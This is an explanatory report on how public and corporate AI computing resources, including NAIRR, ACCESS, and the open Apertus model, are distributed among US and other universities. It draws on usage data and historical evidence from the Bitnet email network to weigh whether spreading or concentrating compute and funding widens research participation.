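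The NAIRR operating centre will not add many GPUs by itself, because its award pays for operations and not for research or equipment, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award comes to $7 million a year, whereas Harvard alone is considering spending $25 million on GPUs. NAIRR therefore depends on machines that other programmes and companies pay for. FedScoop's *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource* reported that Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the centre in 2025. The NSF award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027, according to Allen and Taufer.

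### Who uses the national machines

Almost any US researcher can apply to ACCESS, but people at R1 universities use most of the computing time. White and colleagues analysed XSEDE and ACCESS records across all subjects from 2014 to 2023.

| Type of institution | Share of users | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|
| R1 universities | 70.8% | 77.3% |
| R2 universities | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| Larger master's universities | 5.3% | 1.0% |

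The average R1 user therefore consumed about six times as much computing as the average user at a larger master's university. R1 universities also employ most of the people who need a supercomputer, so this gap does not prove that the system is unfair. A better test would compare each group's share of computing with its share of the researchers who could use it, but the records don't include the second figure.

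Some of the rules favour researchers who are already successful. A professor with no grant can have only one ACCESS research project, while a professor with three grants can have three, and so three times the credits at the same level. Reviewers of the largest requests check whether applicants have enough money and staff to finish the work. When researchers request more time than the machines have, ACCESS cuts large awards more than small ones, which helps small groups, but it also gives priority to projects with NSF grants. NERSC, a national computing centre funded by the Department of Energy, considers a team's track record and its readiness to use many processors at once, according to its 2026 call for AI proposals.

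These rules have good reasons. Grant reviewers have already judged a funded project, and a team that has never used a large machine may waste a lot of time on it. But the rules mean that a university that wins grants gets free computing too.

Researchers also need staff to make use of shared computing. White and colleagues found that the number of people leading active projects stayed about the same over the ten years, while the number of users per leader rose, apparently because more graduate students were running jobs. A professor without graduate students can apply on the same terms as others but has nobody to run the experiments.

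Since then, ACCESS seems to have reached more people. According to its website, by June 2026 it had 58,952 users at 2,082 institutions, and twice as many projects and project leaders as XSEDE had (ACCESS counts everyone with an allocation, even if they haven't used it). Simpler applications may well have brought in newcomers. However, the website doesn't show where the new project leaders work, and a hundred of the institutions could be using most of the computing time.

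Computing time is also very unequal among individuals, with about 10% of users consuming about 90% of it between September 2022 and December 2023. Use is similarly uneven within single universities. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) reports that one person ran 19.2% of all jobs on the system at the University of New South Wales, which had 682 active users. At the University of Sydney, six of 657 users each consumed more than a million processor-hours. Colleagues at one university share the same employer and support staff, so much of this inequality must come from differences in how much computing their projects need.

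Science gateways, which are websites that run standard calculations for their visitors, spread access much more widely. Between September 2022 and December 2023, 35,185 people used them to run jobs on ACCESS machines, three times as many as ran jobs directly, but they consumed only 3% of the computing. Most used tools for biology, such as one that predicts protein structures. Gateways suit people who all need the same program, so they are less useful for AI researchers whose work is to write a new one.

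### Public computing in other countries

Researchers who are eligible for shared computing may still not get it, because there aren't enough machines. Canada's national platform could meet only a fifth of academic demand for GPUs, according to the Brookings figures. Australian universities run large systems of their own. The University of Melbourne's had 915 active users, and its main subjects included mechanical engineering, computing and bioinformatics. Some universities give priority to researchers who help pay for the equipment, which lets well-funded groups move ahead in the queue.

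While ACCESS and NAIRR divide computing time among many projects that applicants propose, Switzerland has used public computing to build one large language model for everybody. Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, its two federal institutes of technology, trained the model, Apertus, with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

### Whether computing time leads to more research

By June 2026, researchers had cited ACCESS in 4,542 publications. These citations show that people use its machines for research, but not how much of that research they would have done without them. Someone who can write a convincing proposal might have published just as much by using a campus cluster or running a smaller experiment.

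A better test would compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with similar ones who narrowly missed it, as Bol and colleagues did for Dutch grants. ACCESS could also compare projects whose awards it cut by different amounts because machines were full. Those cuts come after reviewers have judged the proposals, so they depend less on the proposals' quality. No published study of either kind seems to exist for AI research, and the claim that free GPU time changes which universities produce results remains untested.

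Citation data suggest that shared computing would have a modest effect on a typical paper. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that ten times the hardware was associated with about 19% more citations for a typical language-processing paper. That figure may overstate the benefit of a computing award, because groups with more hardware often have other advantages. But public computing may matter most for projects that would be impossible without it, and the citation data don't measure that benefit.

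### What happened when universities got email

The evidence is better for Bitnet, an email and file-sharing network of the 1980s. US universities joined it one by one, so economists can compare those that had joined with those that had not yet joined.

Agrawal and Goldfarb (2006), in *Restructuring Research*, studied 16,495 papers from seven electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. They looked at every possible pair among 270 US universities and used this equation:

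*Cᵢⱼₜ = βBᵢⱼₜ + αXᵢⱼₜ + μₜ + φᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ*

*Cᵢⱼₜ* is 1 if universities *i* and *j* published a joint paper in year *t*, and *Bᵢⱼₜ* is 1 if both had Bitnet by then. *Xᵢⱼₜ* covers changes at the two universities, such as their research spending. *μₜ* accounts for changes that affect every pair in a year, and *φᵢⱼ* for lasting ties between two universities. *β* is the change in the chance of a joint paper once both universities have Bitnet.

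On average, that chance rose by about 40%. It rose by 133% between top-tier and middle-tier universities, although only from about 0.14% a year to 0.32%. Agrawal and Goldfarb divided the universities into three equal tiers by their earlier NSF funding, so the middle tier runs from 91st to 180th. The effect was largest when the two universities were less than 100 kilometres apart, like MIT and Northeastern, so email seems to have worked best for people who could also meet.

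Joint papers did not increase before both universities had joined Bitnet, even when one already had, which makes it more likely that Bitnet was the cause. The evidence that middle-tier universities published more in total is weaker. They gained about one paper every four years in these journals, and the estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The journals also published a roughly fixed number of papers, so the study measures how papers were divided among universities, not whether engineers did more research.

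Ding and colleagues found that Bitnet had no significant overall effect on life scientists' output. Output rose by 17% at universities ranked 26 to 50 and by 6% at those ranked lower, but not at the top 25, where scientists published in journals with an 11% higher average impact factor. The version published in 2010, *The Impact of Information Technology on Academic Scientists' Productivity and Collaboration Patterns*, used a smaller sample of 3,114 scientists and found a positive overall effect, which was again larger outside elite institutions.

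Both studies suggest that cheap access helps middle-ranked institutions more than the lowest-ranked ones. Ding and colleagues think some scientists at the lowest-ranked institutions may have been too isolated and short of resources for email to make much difference. Free GPUs might likewise make little difference to a professor who teaches four courses a term.

### GPUs are less like email than open models are

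Researchers who share GPUs compete for time on them, whereas an email network becomes more useful as more people join. If the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) doubles its users without adding machines, each user gets half as much time on average.

Like Bitnet, free GPU time lets people use resources remotely. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that researchers at top universities ran the expensive equipment and sent data over Bitnet to colleagues elsewhere for analysis. A professor at a middling university could similarly use free GPU time to run experiments for a project at Stanford. If so, shared computing might increase joint papers more than independent ones, and the Stanford professor might still get most of the credit.

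Two studies that Ding and colleagues describe offer a closer comparison with open models and datasets. In one, agreements between DuPont and the US National Institutes of Health removed many restrictions on the use of genetically engineered mice. Citations to the original papers on the mice then grew faster from institutions that had not worked with the mice before. In the other, collections of biological materials moved to public centres that supplied them to any qualified laboratory. Citations to the related papers rose, and the increase was larger among researchers outside the top 50 US universities.

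Laboratories can breed more mice and grow more cells, so they lose little by sharing them. A model's parameters are even easier to copy. This evidence suggests that publishing a good model is more likely to widen participation than giving out the same amount of computing time, at least for research that starts from a finished model.

Apertus is more open than most open-weight models. According to Schneier on Security, its developers published the code, training data and development process as well as the parameters. A researcher at a small university can therefore check whether a behaviour comes from particular training data, which is impossible if a company publishes only the parameters. The developers aimed to respect data licences, cover local European languages and make the model trustworthy enough for businesses and public administration, rather than to compete with the most capable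 company models.

A public model such as Apertus changes who can study language models more than who builds them. ETH Zurich and EPFL, which built Apertus, are elite universities and had access to a national supercomputing centre. Apertus also competes with free models from Chinese companies, which scientists already use heavily. Its advantage is greatest in research on how training works. Researchers who just want the best results will probably choose another model.

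### Computing time from companies

Companies supply some of NAIRR's resources. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners, including nonprofits, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. In *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025), the cloud company Voltage Park promised a million hours on H100s and help for researchers.

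A million GPU-hours equals 114 GPUs running for a year. That is enough for about 130 ten-run tests of a one-billion-parameter model, which is a lot for academics. The 350,000 H100s in Meta's 2024 order could provide as much computing in under three hours.

Company contributions differ in what they let researchers do. With GPU-hours, researchers can train and examine their own models. With credits for a closed model, they can query it but not look inside it, and the company may replace the model before anyone can repeat the experiment. NAIRR also has "Deep Partnerships", in which companies work directly with academics on selected projects, with topics, deadlines and expectations that vary by company. These partnerships can give a small group access to a company's engineers. However, companies are more likely to support work that interests them, and an academic looking for flaws in a company's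 model may hesitate to rely on that company's credits.

The announcements of these gifts give totals but not the types of university that benefit. If reviewers favour applicants who have trained large models, company computing will go mainly to universities that already have clusters. Company computing is also unlikely to stop many professors from leaving, since pay and the chance to work on the most advanced models would still attract them.

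Klosowski (2026), in *US should help hospitals and universities build AI*, proposes that universities also lend one another spare computing time through the new NAIRR centre. Klosowski founded a project that develops technology for this kind of sharing, and so has an interest in the idea. The main difficulty Klosowski identifies is that a university that pays for electricity and staff but gets little back has no reason to stay. Klosowski recommends a small trial, with published costs and a record of which projects gained access to computing they needed. NSF could usefully publish the same information about NAIRR as a whole.

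### Paying for people

About half of the researchers in the CSET survey said they would hire people first if their budget doubled. One year of the NAIRR centre's award, $7 million, would pay about 105 postdocs the median salary in computing departments, before benefits. Giving those posts to less prestigious universities would probably shift some output towards them, because Zhang and colleagues found that students and postdocs publish almost as much there as at elite universities, and that professors who moved to better-staffed departments ended up with slightly larger groups.

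Departments could easily find applicants for extra PhD places, since they make only one offer for every eight applications. But the extra students might be less productive than those already admitted, and a new student without a GPU may get little done. Wider funding may also fail to raise output, since the winners of the Dutch grants did not publish measurably more.

The United States has spread research money more widely before. According to figures that Agrawal and Goldfarb cite, the share of federal research funding that went to the ten largest research universities fell from 37% in 1958 to 20% by 1990, and most of the share they lost went to middle-tier universities. In economics, working at an elite university raised a researcher's output in the 1970s but not in the 1990s. Wider funding may have contributed to this change, but communication also became much cheaper during those decades,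 so nobody can tell how much the funding mattered.

Some programmes pay for the support that helps professors win grants. NSF's GRANTED programme gave $14 million to a group of historically Black institutions in Atlanta for a shared research administration and commercialisation office, AIP reports. Allen and Taufer note that another programme, which helped new computing faculty outside the main research universities, is now inactive. They also point to a $293 million Department of Energy call for AI projects that gave applicants about six weeks for the first stage. Universities with proposal staff and existing partners can respond that quickly, but others may not apply.

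Better evidence should soon be available on EPSCoR, the main federal programme for states that receive little research money. A US law (published on govinfo) requires a report on how much research capacity and quality those states gained between August 2022 and December 2026. The report will be most useful if it compares them with similar states outside the programme, because research spending has been growing in many places.

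Another proposal, from an essay on Schneier on Security, is for universities to pay students and postdocs more and limit the pay of star professors. A department with 40 professors could pay six postdocs by withholding a $10,000 raise from each professor. The essay argues that academics also value freedom and recognition, and cites research showing that companies can hire people for about 20% less when the job allows them to publish. This gives universities an advantage, but it is small compared with the pay gap at the top, where academic AI researchers at the 99th percentile earn 80% less than their equivalents in industry.

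Better pay for junior people at least reaches those most likely to leave. The essay cites a 2025 study in which highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times more likely to move to industry than average researchers with ten years' experience. Limiting senior pay is riskier, because a university that does it alone can lose its best-known professors to another, and an agreement among US universities to hold pay down could break competition law.

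### The case for concentrating resources

Spreading computing time across many teams can leave each with too little. If NAIRR divided Voltage Park's million hours equally among 900 teams, each would get about 1,100. By Khandelwal and colleagues' figures, that is enough to train a one-billion-parameter model once, but not a 2.8-billion-parameter model. If 35 teams shared the same hours, each could do a proper ten-run test of the larger model.

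Large projects also need engineers, and a single centre can employ them more cheaply than dozens of universities can. If reviewers can identify the best groups, giving those groups more resources should produce better research than dividing resources equally. Schneier on Security favours spreading salaries, but it cites a study of papers from 1900 to 2011 in which those by larger teams had more impact. However, the members of a large team can work at different universities.

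For ordinary papers, the returns to extra hardware seem to fall quickly. In Chen and colleagues' largest estimate, papers with ten times the hardware have 61% more citations on average. Suppose a paper from a group with four GPUs gets ten citations. A paper from a group with forty would get about 16, while ten groups with four each would get 100 between them. Even if the true effect of hardware were twice as large, spreading the GPUs across ten groups would still produce far more citations in total.

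That calculation assumes that the ten groups already exist and that each has an idea as good as the large group's. If a funder also had to pay ten professors and their students, the total cost would be far more than that of the GPUs. The calculation also counts a hundred citations to minor papers as better than 16 to an important one. There is little similar evidence on grants. The Dutch study compares researchers who won a grant with those who didn't, so it can't show whether one grant of €1 million produces more than four of €250,000.

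Funders can decide separately how to distribute computing equipment and how to distribute access to it. A country can buy one large cluster, employ one team of engineers and still divide most of the computing hours among small projects, keeping a few weeks a year for a model that no university could train alone. Whether that changes who produces results would depend on which researchers get the hours, and on whether their universities give them the time and students to use those hours.
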